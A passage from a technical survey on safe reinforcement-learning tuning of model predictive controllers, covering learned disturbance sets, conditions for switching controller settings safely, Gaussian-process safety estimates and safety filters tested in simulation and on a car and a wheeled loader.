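Zanon and Gros tested the scheme in two simulations. The first used a linear system with one input and two states, position and velocity, which both had to stay between −1 and 1. The true disturbance set was a regular octagon, but the learned W could have only four faces, so it could not match the octagon exactly. The simulation ran for 200 steps, with a planning horizon of 20 steps and no exploration.

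The target position was −1 at first, 1 from step 25 to step 120, and −1 afterwards. Both targets lie on a limit, so the safety margin determines how close the system can get to them. RL first trimmed the conservative initial set, mainly towards the lower left. After the target moved, the set did not change until step 34, when the tightened upper limit on position began to restrict the plan. RL then fitted the upper right part of the set more closely. This reduced the long-run margin at the upper position limit by about 0.019, roughly 2% of the distance from the centre to the limit.

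In a further run, RL also adjusted the feedback gain. The terminal set grew, the margins shrank and performance improved.

At the end, the hull of the recorded errors had 28 faces and, because it is two-dimensional, 28 corners. If these come from 200 independent errors, about 14% of the errors were corners, and the next error would have had a similar chance of falling outside the hull. The theorem's assumption that all new errors stay inside the hull would therefore probably have failed within a few steps. Safety could still hold, because it only requires errors to stay inside W, and a four-sided W extends beyond the hull in many places. So the guarantee relied on this extra space, which RL reduces where a limit restricts performance.

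The second simulation was of an evaporator, which concentrates a liquid by boiling off part of it. The controller adjusted a pressure and a flow to regulate the concentration of the product and the pressure in the vessel. The feed and the temperatures varied at random:

| Uncertain quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Feed concentration | 5 ± 0.5 |
| Feed flow | 10 ± 0.5 |
| Feed temperature | 40 ± 4 |
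| Cooling water temperature | 25 ± 5 |

The product concentration had to stay at or above 25, and without disturbances the cheapest steady state has a concentration of exactly 25. With disturbances, a controller that ran there would frequently violate the limit, so it has to target a higher concentration, which raises the operating cost. The planner used a linear model of the nonlinear process, so W had to cover the resulting errors as well as the random variations.

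RL adjusted the cost function, the disturbance set W and the feedback gain over 10,000 samples, and all three had stopped changing by the end. The learned W was larger than the initial one but followed the upper left part of the error set more closely. The new W and feedback gain together moved the terminal set towards the operating point with the lowest cost. This result supports the idea that the best disturbance set for a task need not be the smallest.

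The paper shows how the sets changed, but gives no figures for the savings in operating cost or the number of violations. It also warns that a controller based on a linear model might perform poorly or even be unsafe when nonlinearities are strong. The two simulations show that the algorithm can run and improve its margins, but they are weak evidence about how often it would violate constraints on a real plant.

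### Tests on real machines

In their survey, Reiter and colleagues list several later hardware experiments in which RL tuned an MPC controller, including ones on a water tank in 2022 and on racing drones and race cars in 2024. Their table marks the 2021 journal version of Zanon and Gros's paper as a real-world experiment, which appears to be a mistake. Reiter and colleagues conclude that the theory is solid but that researchers still have to show large practical improvements across different domains.

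Most of the more recent tests concern related methods without the safe-design constraint:

| Work | Real machine | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning of Neural Network Approximate MPC* (2025) | A pole on a cart and a small balancing robot | System parameters of the MPC that a neural network imitates, without retraining the network |
| *Parameter-Robust MPPI* (2026) | A quadcopter with a payload on a cable | Unknown physical parameters |
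| *Model-Agnostic Meta Learning* (2026) | A laboratory platform | MPC settings that adapt quickly to new reference trajectories |

*Fine-Tuning of Neural Network Approximate MPC without Retraining via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) started from settings that already completed the task and improved both of its controllers within 20 experiments, or 10 to 15 minutes of operation. *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (2026) is the most relevant to safety because its flights had complex safety requirements, but it estimates parameters rather than using RL to tune a tube. *Model-Agnostic Meta Learning for Differentiable MPC* (2026) differentiates the planner, as Zanon and Gros do, but tunes the policy directly instead of using the planner's cost as a value function. It found that tuning converged much faster when the system was identified at the same time.

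*MPC4RL* (2025), a software package for this kind of learning, includes a simulated example without a robust planner. The optimal operating point was again on a limit, and the controller learned to stay away from the limit because violations were penalized. The violations stopped only when a learned correction had grown slightly larger than the average disturbance, and learning took about 20 episodes to converge. A robust planner with a valid W would have stayed away from the limit from the start.

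These experiments make it plausible that RL can tune predictive controllers on real machines in a reasonable time, but none of them tests whether the constraints hold while RL reshapes the disturbance set of a robust MPC.

### How hard the separation is

Kungurtsev and colleagues, including Gros, describe a "hard separation" between learning for safety and learning for performance in this family of methods. They say that set-membership identification learns the disturbance set, the robust MPC enforces safety by construction, and RL optimises performance in parallel.

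This is accurate for the rule that determines which sets are allowed. A recorded error remains binding however much it costs to respect it, and RL cannot remove it. Changes to the cost weights cannot invalidate the guarantee either. Kungurtsev and colleagues add that any adjustment of W must account for all past data, and that safety-critical limits should arguably not be modified at all. (The list of adjustable settings in the 2019 paper formally includes the constants in those limits, but neither simulation changes them.)

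But the separation is not complete in the original scheme, because RL chooses among the allowed sets according to performance. In the example with errors in a disc of radius 0.1, a task that pushes the first state against its limit favours the unturned square. An error of 0.12 in that direction would fall outside this square but inside the turned one. Both squares satisfy the safe-design constraint, and the same data support both, but the task leads RL to choose the one with no spare room in the direction where an unexpected error is most likely to cause a violation.

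The first simulation shows the same tendency. RL began to fit the upper right part of the set more closely only when the upper position limit started to restrict the plan. The closer fit improves performance and is harmless as long as W contains every future error. Otherwise, tuning for performance has removed a margin that might have prevented a violation.

Tuning for performance also affects which errors the controller records. As RL moves the evaporator towards cheaper operating points, a linear model can produce errors that did not occur elsewhere, and the existing hull may not contain them.

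A designer could make the separation stricter by requiring W to contain the hull plus a fixed margin. RL could still choose the shape of W, but it could not remove the margin to improve performance. The designer would have to choose the size of the margin from knowledge of the machine or from statistical assumptions, and the controller would lose some performance near the limits.

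## Changing a controller while it runs

Zanon and Gros check every new setting against the safe-design constraint as if the controller would keep that setting forever. In a follow-up paper, *Learning for MPC with Stability & Safety Guarantees* (2020; published in *Automatica* in 2022), Gros and Zanon point out that this is not enough, because a sequence of controllers can violate a constraint or drive the state away from its target even if each of them would do neither when used alone. They set out conditions that prevent both.

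### Stable controllers that are unstable together

Suppose a system has two states and no disturbance. Under controller 1 the next state is A₁x, and under controller 2 it is A₂x, with

A₁ = [[0, 2], [0.1, 0]] and A₂ = [[0, 0.1], [2, 0]]

A linear system is stable if all eigenvalues of its matrix are smaller than 1 in magnitude. Here both matrices have eigenvalues of about ±0.45, so either controller alone brings the state to zero. Alternating them does the opposite:

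| Step | Controller 1 only | Controllers 1 and 2 in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0.2) | (0, 4) |
| 3 | (0.4, 0) | (8, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 0.04) | (0, 16) |

Controller 1 first doubles the state and then divides it by ten. The alternating sequence always replaces Controller 1 just before the division, so the second component grows by a factor of 4 every two steps.

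Lyapunov functions, the energy-like measures of distance from the target, show what goes wrong. One such measure is the larger of |x₁| and 4.47|x₂| for controller 1, and the larger of 4.47|x₁| and |x₂| for controller 2. Each controller reduces its own measure to 0.447 of its value at every step. But at the state (2, 0), the first measure is 2 and the second is 8.94, so switching from controller 1 to controller 2 raises the relevant measure by a factor of 4.47, and the next step only brings it down to twice its value before the switch.

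Keeping each controller for at least two steps would solve the problem. The measure then falls to 0.2 of its value before a switch multiplies it by at most 4.47, so it still shrinks overall.

### Safe controllers that change in the wrong state

In the running example, a controller designed for disturbances of up to 0.1 is safe if it starts in |x| ≤ 1, and one designed for disturbances of up to 0.2 is safe if it starts in |x| ≤ 0.5.

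Suppose the state is 0.8 when the learning algorithm raises the bound from 0.1 to 0.2. With the larger bound, even full braking cannot rule out a violation within three steps, so the new robust MPC has no acceptable plan.

Conditions on the timing of updates help only with changes that can wait. If the real disturbances are still below 0.1, the old controller would have kept the system safe, and only the timing of the update was wrong. But if a measured error of 0.2 forced the change, the old bound is wrong too, so postponing the update does not restore the guarantee, and the controller has to relax its constraints instead.

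### Three conditions for safety

Gros and Zanon write θ for all the adjustable settings and X_θ for the set of states from which the robust MPC with those settings has a plan. They require that:

1. the settings satisfy the safe-design constraint
2. the settings make the MPC recursively feasible
3. the controller switches to new settings only when the current state lies in X_θ for those new settings.

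Under these conditions, the constraints hold at all times with probability at least σ (Theorem 1 of the paper). Like η in the earlier paper, σ is the probability that the model covers every possible transition, and it is just as hard to calculate. The theorem holds because each MPC starts in a state from which it can keep the system safe, and it does so until the next MPC takes over in a state from which it can do the same.

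The controller can check the third condition without computing X_θ. It can solve the old and new MPC problems in parallel at every step and switch as soon as the new one has a solution.

Some changes can be made safely at any time. If learning changes only the cost, X_θ stays the same. If it moves to a smaller parameter set inside the current one, the old plan remains valid. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) relies on the same argument, with a set of models that only shrinks and a safe set that only grows. In *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC*, by contrast, the learned disturbance set grows to include each new disturbance, so an update can invalidate a plan that was valid before.

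### Wait, shorten the step or constrain the learning

The simplest rule is to wait until the new problem is feasible, and it predates the combination with RL. *Stabilizing predictive control with persistence of excitation for constrained linear systems* (2018) proposed replacing a whole MPC controller when the new problem is feasible and its optimal cost is falling. Invariant sets take a lot of computation to update for large systems, but the controller can spread this work over several time steps.

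The wait may never end. If the running example performs best near x = 0.8, the old controller holds the state there, so it never enters the interval |x| ≤ 0.5 required for the new settings. Learning then stops, even though the new settings are good.

Gros and Zanon's first remedy is backtracking. If the new MPC still has no plan after a set number of time steps, the algorithm recomputes the settings using a shorter step in the same direction. In the running example, with a long planning horizon, a bound of 0.1 + δ makes the interval |x| ≤ 1 − 5δ safe, so at x = 0.8 the controller can accept a bound of up to 0.14. If the algorithm shortens the step by 10% after each failure, the controller accepts a bound of 0.139 after nine reductions. The new settings then force the planned state inward to about 0.67, which allows the bound to increase again.

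The probability of waiting forever falls to at most 1 − σ as the step size goes to zero (Theorem 2). When the step is short, the old and new sets X_θ differ only by a thin region, and an update stays blocked only while the state remains in that region. Random disturbances make the state unlikely to stay there. If they are uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, the state has at most a 5% chance of landing in a region with a total width of 0.01 at any given step. The chance that it stays there for ten steps in a row is below one in a trillion.

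This argument depends on random disturbances affecting every state. Gros and Zanon call this a technical assumption that a longer proof could relax. The theorem also gives no limit on the waiting time.

The other remedy is to add feasibility as a constraint on the learning step. The algorithm accepts new settings only if the MPC has a plan from every state that the current input could lead to under the new disturbance set. The controller can then update at every time step without a trial period (Theorem 3). The learning step is smaller, however, because the settings must work for the worst possible next state instead of one that the controller has already measured. If the current input holds the predicted state at 0.8, the next state could be as high as 0.8 plus the new bound, so the largest acceptable bound is 0.117.

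| Rule | Bound accepted at x = 0.8 | Cost in learning speed | Can learning stop forever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for feasibility | None until \|x\| ≤ 0.5, then 0.2 | A wait of unknown length, then a full step | Yes |
| Shorten the step | Up to 0.14 | Failed attempts, then a partial step | Very unlikely if the step can become short enough |
| Constrain the learning | Up to 0.117 | Small steps and a harder learning problem, but no wait | No, with probability 1 under similar assumptions |

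*Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems* (2026) applies the last rule to model estimation. It limits how much the estimator can change the parameters at each update, so that the planner still has a solution.

Other recent work on tuning MPC leaves this problem open. *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions* (2025) relaxes its safety constraints to keep the planning problem solvable during training, and does not address recursive feasibility. *Policy Optimization with Differentiable MPC* (2026) leaves constraint satisfaction at every learning iteration to future work.

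### Stability in the joint space of state and settings

The safety conditions do not ensure that the state settles. Suppose both components of the state in the alternating example must stay between −1 and 1, and the system starts at (0, 0.1). Alternation takes the larger component to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.8. The third condition forbids the next switch because it would lead to 1.6, but by then the state has already grown eightfold within the constraints.

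To prove stability, Gros and Zanon measure progress in the state and the settings together:

W = V_θ(x) + ζ|θ − θ*|

V_θ is the Lyapunov function of the MPC with settings θ, θ* is the final result of learning, and ζ is a positive constant. Theorem 5 makes three further assumptions:

- With any fixed settings, V_θ decreases until the state reaches a small region around the target. Disturbances prevent it from settling exactly.
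- Every update reduces the distance to θ* to at most r times its previous value, with r below 1.
- An update changes V_θ by at most a constant, α_V, times the size of the change in θ.

If the distance to θ* is D before an update, the update can be no longer than (1 + r)D. It therefore raises V_θ by at most α_V(1 + r)D. At the same time, the second term of W falls by at least ζ(1 − r)D. The fall outweighs the rise if

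ζ ≥ α_V(1 + r)/(1 − r)

For r = 0.9, for example, ζ must be at least 19α_V. With such a ζ, W falls at every step, with or without an update, until the state is in the small region for the current settings.

The same calculation limits the total length of all future updates to D(1 + r)/(1 − r), so learning can add only a limited amount to V_θ. These assumptions rule out switching forever between two controllers, because the settings would then never get closer to a final value. The controller can update at every time step, but the state may temporarily move away from its target.

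The assumption of steady progress towards θ* is strong. RL estimates its gradients from noisy data, so some updates go in the wrong direction, and Gros and Zanon describe the assumption as valid only asymptotically, as the amount of data grows. Theorem 6 drops the assumption and treats the updates as another disturbance. It guarantees only that their effect on the state is bounded and disappears once the settings stop changing. This is a much weaker result for an algorithm that keeps adjusting a controller for years.

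### Gros and Zanon's two simulations

The first simulation was built to make updates difficult. The system is

s⁺ = 1.1s + 0.1a + w

where s is the state and a is the input. The state must not exceed 0.1, and the cost rewards states as close to that limit as possible. The policy is a = −Ks plus an offset, and the largest allowed input is 10 − 0.5K, so a higher gain K leaves less force available. (The paper gives the disturbance bound as 0.1, but its results fit only a bound of 0.01.)

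Starting from a gain of 2, learning finds the best gain, 11, in one iteration. The old controller can bring the state back from as low as −8.9, but the new one only from −4.4, and the simulation starts at −8. From −8, the state would fall to −8.35 and keep falling even with the new controller's largest input. The old controller's largest input raises it to −7.9.

With backtracking, the controller made no update until the step was short enough and the state was close enough. With constrained learning, it updated at every step, but each update lowered the largest available input while the state was still far away, so the system converged more slowly. Both versions eventually reached the best settings. Waiting would also have worked in this example, since the system's equations show that the old controller needs only about 16 steps to bring the state up to −4.4.

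The second simulation closely resembled the earlier paper's first test. The algorithm updated the settings every 20 steps. V_θ sometimes rose at early updates but fell between them, while W fell throughout this early phase, as Theorem 5 predicts. Gros and Zanon could calculate W only afterwards, because they used the average settings of the last 100 learning rounds as θ*. The simulation illustrates the stability theorem, but it does not test the update rule, because backtracking never had to reject or shorten a step.

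### Minimum times and budgets for switching

Research on switched systems offers another way to keep a sequence stable, which is to require a minimum time between changes. Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, study an algorithm that chooses among a fixed list of stabilising controllers for a known system. From the recorded disturbances, it calculates what each controller would have cost if it had been running all along, and it favours those with the lowest totals. If no controller lets the state grow to more than κρᵗ times its initial size after t steps, apart from the effect of disturbances, the state stays bounded when the minimum time τ satisfies

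τ > log κ / log(1/ρ)

For the alternating example, κ is 4.47 and ρ is 0.447, so τ must exceed 1.86. This agrees with the two steps found above.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the minimum-time rule in simulation on four controllers, two of which make the system unstable when alternated. With randomly changing costs, the algorithm did about equally well without the rule. When they designed the costs to provoke switching between those two controllers, removing the minimum time led to much larger states and higher costs. Switching without a minimum time can therefore be harmful, but ordinary learning may not cause the problem often.

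A bounded state can still be unsafe, however. With the constants used in this test, the theorem guarantees only that the state stays below about 290, although each disturbance is at most 0.2. A system with limits on its state also needs the feasibility conditions.

*Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) derives a similar minimum time for linear systems with unknown dynamics, where the controller has to learn the policies it switches between.

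Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, replace the minimum time with a condition on the state. Their controllers are neural networks with a known gain, which is the largest factor by which the network can amplify its input. The system can switch to a new network if

g_s(g_c + 1)|x| ≤ r

where g_s is the gain of the system, g_c is the gain of the new network and r is a budget for that update. If g_s = 2 and r = 1, a network with a gain of 4 can take over only when |x| is at most 0.1, while one with a gain of 1 can do so up to 0.25. If the condition fails, the old network stays in place. In the version they tested, the squares of all the budgets must have a finite sum, so later updates require smaller states or gentler networks.

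In 50 simulated runs with two robots crossing a narrow passage, updating the network during the run reduced the average cost by 35.1% compared with a network trained beforehand. With sudden pushes added, the reduction was 40.3%. The stability proof does not require the optimisation to finish, which helps when there is little time to compute. However, obstacle avoidance was only a penalty in the cost, so the proof does not rule out collisions. Saccani and colleagues leave margins for model error to future work.

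### Learning from trials which settings are safe

All these conditions depend on a model of the system or on known bounds on its response. A different approach is to try settings, record which ones violated a constraint, and predict which others are safe.

Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri (2022), in *Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes*, developed such a method because the scheme of Zanon and Gros needs a fixed linear prediction model to keep the computation manageable. After each trial they record z(θ), the largest constraint violation with settings θ, which is negative if the system stayed within its limits. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and its uncertainty at every untested point, then estimates z for other settings. With a required probability of 90%, the RL step can choose only settings that satisfy

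m(θ) + 1.28 s(θ) ≤ 0

where m is the predicted value and s its standard deviation. Settings with a prediction of −0.1 pass if s is 0.05 but fail if it is 0.1.

This method avoids the switching problem by changing the settings only between trials. Airaldi and colleagues assume that every trial starts from the same state, so an update never happens in an unsuitable state. The method therefore suits a drone that repeats a flight, but not a chemical plant that runs for months without a restart.

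They tested it on a simulated quadrotor in wind. Eight parameters of the prediction model were wrong by about 20%, and the algorithm could adjust only two of them plus a safety margin on the constraints. Over 50 trials, averaged over 100 simulations, the version that started without data had 57% fewer unsafe trials than the same RL algorithm without the safety estimate, and the version that started with five data points from earlier simulations had 64% fewer. Both versions learned faster than the unprotected algorithm and ended with costs about 20% higher than those of a controller that knew the true model.

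Sometimes no settings meet the required probability, especially at the start, when there is little data. The algorithm then lowers the requirement until an update becomes possible. This weakens the safety condition so that learning can continue, whereas Gros and Zanon's backtracking keeps the condition and takes a smaller step. Airaldi and colleagues acknowledge that lowering the requirement reduces safety, and that the algorithm can still get stuck if no settings are acceptable at any probability.

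Hirt, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2024), in *Safe and Stable Closed-Loop Learning for Neural-Network-Supported Model Predictive Control*, add a condition for stability. They use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial based on a statistical model of the earlier results. A trial counts as stable if the distance to the target at every step k satisfies

|xₖ − x*| ≤ max(c·χᵏ|x₀ − x*|, ν)

Here x* is the target state, c is a positive constant and χ is below 1, so the permitted distance shrinks until it reaches a small remainder ν. A Gaussian process predicts the margin each set of parameters would leave below this limit, and the algorithm favours trials for which even a pessimistic prediction is acceptable.

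In the test, the MPC had to swing up a simulated double pendulum using a model with wrong masses and lengths. A small neural network with 43 adjustable parameters modified its cost function. The confidence parameter sets how many standard deviations the pessimistic prediction lies below the expected value:

| Confidence parameter | Expected upper limit on violating runs | Runs that violated the condition |
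|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.7% | 26 of 400 (6.5%) |
| 2 | 4.6% | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |

The best controller found with the higher setting reached the upright position faster and with less oscillation than the initial one. But the limits in the table come from a simplified calculation. The theorem needs a larger confidence parameter, which Hirt and colleagues describe as often too conservative. They also kept the violations low by widening the search range only gradually. The method started from 100 parameter sets already known to be safe. These are easy to collect in a simulation, but finding them on a real machine could be as dangerous as the learning itself.

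Later work tries to reduce the number of risky or wasted trials. *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC* (2025) notes that SafeOpt, an established algorithm for safe Bayesian optimisation, tends to explore the whole safe region, including parts irrelevant to performance. It proposes a tuning method that needs fewer samples and still has guarantees for its performance constraints. *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control* (2025) combines Bayesian optimisation with gradient estimates from RL, so each trial also indicates which way to change the settings.

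*UQ-ACE* (2026) learns a set of plausible models of the controlled system from the trials and uses them to estimate the probability that a new controller would be stable near its operating point. If that probability is too low, it rejects the controller without testing it on the machine, even if the controller's performance looks promising.

*Policy-Conditioned Koopman Representations for Parameterized Closed-Loop Systems* (2026) avoids changing the controller while it runs. Its method uses data collected beforehand to learn how the system behaves with different controller parameters, and keeps only the region of parameters that passes tests on separate data. It then optimises the parameters once within that region and leaves them fixed. This removes the risks of switching, but the controller cannot adapt if the machine changes.

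## A safety filter around any learned policy

In most of the methods so far, RL or statistics adjusts the model, cost or margins of a predictive controller, but the policy is always the planner. With a safety filter, the learner can instead be a neural network, a list of rules or a human driver. It proposes an input at each step, and the filter changes that input only if it is unsafe.

The architecture goes back at least to 1998, when Seto and co-authors let a trusted controller take over from experimental controllers so that engineers could tune them on a running system. In *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019), Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues use a car to explain why the safety part can be fairly simple. Checking that the car can still brake to a low speed takes only a short plan, while driving comfortably requires planning much further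 ahead.

### The nearest input with a safe way out

The filter that Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, designed for linear systems is a tube MPC with an unusual objective. Given the state x and the learner's proposal u_L, it minimises

|u_L − u|

subject to these conditions:

| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| u = v₀ + K(x − z₀) | The applied input is the first planned input plus a correction |
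| x − z₀ ∈ R | The tube around the plan contains the measured state |
| zᵢ₊₁ = Azᵢ + Bvᵢ | The plan follows the disturbance-free model |
| zᵢ ∈ X ⊖ R and vᵢ ∈ U ⊖ KR | The plan leaves room for the tube |
| z_N ∈ Ω ⊖ R | The plan ends in the terminal set |

R is a tube of constant width, extending 0.2 either side of the plan in the running example, and Ω is the terminal set. The objective does not include performance, which the learner optimizes. The rest of the plan is a backup that the filter uses only if it later fails to find a new one.

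In the running example, the whole interval |x| ≤ 1 can serve as Ω, so a one-step plan is enough. The safety check is then |1.2x + u| ≤ 0.9, the same as for the Berkeley planner. At x = 0.9 this requires 1.08 + u ≤ 0.9, or u ≤ −0.18. The filter changes a proposed input of +0.1 to −0.18, leaves −0.25 unchanged, and changes −0.5 to −0.3 because of the input limit.

For larger systems, designers often know only a small terminal set. With the set from the original tube calculation, |z| ≤ 0.229, the filter at x = 0.9 replaces +0.1 with −0.29 if it plans ten steps ahead and with −0.20 if it plans twenty. As the horizon grows, the replacement approaches −0.18. A longer horizon makes the filter less intrusive but takes more computation.

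### Why the proposal cannot break the constraints

Suppose that every disturbance lies in W and that the problem has a solution at the first step.

1. The filter applies u. Its feedback keeps the error inside the tube for every disturbance in W, so the next state is close enough to z₁ to satisfy the constraints.
2. If the problem has a solution at the new state, the filter stores the new plan and applies its first input. Step 1 then holds again.
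3. If there is no solution, the filter ignores the learner and applies the next input of the stored plan, with the feedback correction. The state stays in the tube around that plan.
4. If the stored plan runs out, the state is in Ω, where a known controller keeps it within the constraints. The filter uses that controller until it finds a new plan.

The proposal appears only in the objective, so it affects only which safe input the filter applies. The proof holds for any proposal, including one from a learner that has failed completely or one chosen to cause a violation.

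If Ω is invariant in the usual sense, the problem is recursively feasible and steps 3 and 4 never occur. Wabersich and Zeilinger include these steps because they also allow terminal sets that are not invariant, as long as some known controller keeps the state within the constraints from there. This lets the terminal set grow during operation. Every state from which the filter has found a plan is safe, and every state between them is also safe because the conditions are convex. For example, if the filter has found plans at 0.9 and −0.9, it can use the whole interval between them as its new terminal set. The model and W stay the same, but a short plan can now be enough where a long one was needed before.

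The filter was tested in simulation on a mass with a spring and a damper, using a model whose parameters were wrong by 20%. The proposed inputs were sine waves chosen to produce informative data, with no RL involved. Without the filter, they would have violated the constraints within the first few steps. The filter changed them only near the edge of the safe set. The tube came from 600 measurements and met its condition with a probability of 0.97, so the guarantee in this test was probabilistic.

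The nonlinear version, which appeared in *Automatica* in 2021, cannot use a single matrix K to correct errors. It multiplies the limits i steps ahead by 1 − εᵢ, where

εᵢ₊₁ = εᵢ + ε(√ρ)ⁱ, starting from ε₀ = 0

The constant ρ describes how slowly feedback removes an error, and ε sets how much error the plan tolerates. If the filter finds no plan over N steps, it looks for one over N − 1 steps, then N − 2, until the system reaches the terminal set. Plans must also stay where the learned model is accurate enough.

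The theorem states that suitable settings exist if the model's uncertainty changes slowly enough from one state to the next. The exact bounds are hard to compute, so Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the settings for their simulated pendulum by experiment. With ρ = 0.999, ε = 0.02 and 50 steps, the limits shrink to about 1% of their original size by the end of the plan. This works only because the limits shrink towards zero, the angle at which the pendulum hangs at rest. The learner had to swing the pendulum up to 180° without passing 190°. The filter allowed only cautious movements while its model was based on ten data points, then allowed a complete swing-up once the model included about 18,000 points from those first episodes.

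### Backup plans, barriers and shields

The predictive filter counts a state as safe if it can find a plan from that state. The optimisation therefore defines the set of safe states implicitly, and the filter never computes the full set. Two other kinds of filter describe safety more directly.

A control barrier function is a function h(x) that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. From every safe state, some allowed input must satisfy a one-step condition such as

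h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − s)h(x), with s between 0 and 1

Among the inputs that meet this condition, the filter applies the one closest to the policy's proposal, so h can fall towards zero but never below it. In continuous time, the condition limits how fast h may fall. For many machines this limit is linear in the input, so the filter only has to solve a small quadratic program.

The difficult part is finding h. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, construct it for linear systems from any convex invariant set. They find the factor by which the set must be scaled for its edge to pass through x, and subtract that factor from 1. For the interval |x| ≤ 1, this gives h(x) = 1 − |x|.

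The setting s determines how early the filter intervenes. Suppose a learner in the running example starts at x = 0.5 and always proposes 0.3. The filter allows for the worst disturbance, but none occurs:

| Step | Input with s = 1 | Next state | Input with s = 0.5 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 1 | −0.18 | 0.90 | −0.055 | 0.725 |
| 2 | −0.18 | 0.90 | −0.108 | 0.763 |
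| Later | −0.18 | 0.90 | −0.16 | 0.80 |

With s = 1, the filter does nothing at first and then changes the input by 0.48 in one step. With s = 0.5, it brakes gradually, but the state settles at 0.8 instead of 0.9. Braking gradually therefore reduces the performance of a machine that runs best near its limit.

Shielding is a cruder method that checks whether the proposed action keeps the next state in a known safe set and, if it does not, switches to a fixed backup policy. If the backup in the running example pushes back with full force, a proposal of +0.1 at x = 0.9 becomes −0.3, although −0.18 would have been enough. If the learner keeps proposing +0.1 and there are no disturbances, the shield overrides it twice, lets it through once, and goes on switching between full force and the proposal, whereas the predictive filter applies a steady −0.18.

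| Method | Computed beforehand | Solved at each step | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive filter | A tube and a terminal set, which can be small | An MPC problem over the whole horizon | No large safe set needed in advance, but the online problem grows with the horizon and the number of states |
| Barrier function | A function h that is valid throughout the safe set | A small optimisation over one input | Fast online, but h is hard to find for many states and coupled constraints |
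| Shield | A backup policy and a safe set | A check, then a choice between two inputs | Very fast with a ready-made set, slower if the shield has to simulate the backup instead |

The choice between a barrier and a predictive filter depends mainly on whether to do most of the work before the machine runs or while it is running. A barrier suits a fast machine whose limits never change. If the machine will meet new obstacles, a predictive filter is a better fit because its planner can add them as constraints at the next step, whereas a barrier designed for the old limits may no longer be valid.

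### Filters on real machines

In 2021, Tearle and co-authors tested a predictive filter on a miniature remote-controlled race car, driven by a person or a neural network trained to imitate a driver. The filter kept the car within the track during aggressive manoeuvres. Later experiments used much larger machines.

In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) put a filter between a human driver and a full-size electric car. The filter's barrier function is a neural network trained on a reachability calculation for a car model with eight states. On a closed course, the driver tried to race around an oval with 20 m straights and turns of 12 m radius, and the filter had to keep the car within 3 m of the centreline.

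The real car stayed on the track throughout. Before the turns, the filter cut the requested torque by more than 1,200 Nm, and the car slowed from 13.5 m/s to 9.7 m/s. Taking a turn of 12 m radius at 13.5 m/s requires about 1.5 g of sideways acceleration, more than ordinary tyres can deliver, so a filter that acted only at the edge of the track would have acted too late. Near the edges of the track, the filter changed the steering angle by up to 0.6 rad, most of the car's 0.71 rad range. In one turn the driver steered too little, and the filter kept the car on the track. In a later simulation of the driver's inputs without the filter, the car left the track.

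This is strong evidence that a filter can correct a person at the limits of a car's grip, but there is no proof that the learned barrier keeps the car safe. The exact safe set is too hard to compute for this car, so the researchers compared their networks with a larger network. In simulation, the networks in that comparison still had a failure rate of about 8% after longer training.

The largest machine is a 23.2-ton Caterpillar wheeled loader that bends in the middle to steer. In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026) had only a GPS receiver, a steering-angle sensor and a motion sensor, and could not measure which gear was engaged. They trained two policies with RL. One turns speed commands into engine, gear and brake commands 100 times a second. The other chooses speed and steering commands to follow a given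 path, and a predictive filter corrects these commands four times a second.

The lower policy also handles the complicated behaviour of the engine and transmission, so the filter can predict the machine's motion with a simple formula for how speed and steering respond to commands. Every plan must end in a state from which the loader can stop before it reaches an obstacle. If the filter finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the stored one and then stops the loader, as in the proof above.

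During a production cycle, the loader drove through narrow corridors where it loads and unloads material. The researchers deliberately set the path 0.75 m from the corridor wall. Half the machine's width is 1.5 m, so following the path exactly would have driven the loader's side into the wall. The filter kept the side about 0.5 m from the wall and then returned the machine to its path. The paper reports a single cycle, which shows that the method works but doesn't provide a failure rate.

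### Late and chattering corrections

A basic predictive filter minimises only the change to the current input. Its objective does not favour slowing down gradually over a sharp correction later if both are safe, and the best correction can differ greatly from one step to the next.

Roullier and colleagues compared three predictive filters in simulation on a long path with several obstacles. The basic filter corrects one command at a time. A multi-step filter predicts what the learned policy would do over the whole horizon and minimises the total change to those commands. Their own filter also penalises distance from the predicted path. As an obstacle pushes the machine further off this path, the filter gives more weight to returning to it and less to preserving the original commands.

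| Result | Basic filter | Multi-step filter | Filter with path term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tracking error | 1.65 m in the first 27 s | 3.60 m | 1.49 m |
| Smallest distance to an obstacle | 0.17 m | 1.59 m | 1.08 m |
| Mean rate of change of the speed command | 2.04 m/s² | 0.14 m/s² | 0.23 m/s² |
| Time to finish | Never finished | 177 s | 137 s |

The basic filter satisfied the safety constraints, but after 27 seconds it started chattering in front of the first obstacle, and the loader never got past. On a real loader, such rapid changes could damage the transmission. Only the filter with the path term ran on the real machine, so the two filters were compared only in simulation.

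This largely answers the objection, but the smoother filters no longer make only the smallest change needed for safety. All three also penalise abrupt changes in the commands, so they can alter a proposal that was already safe.

### Safe but stuck

The safety proof guarantees that the state stays within its limits, but not that the robot finishes its task. A parked robot satisfies most safety constraints, and a filter that keeps correcting a learner headed for an unreachable goal may hold the robot in place indefinitely.

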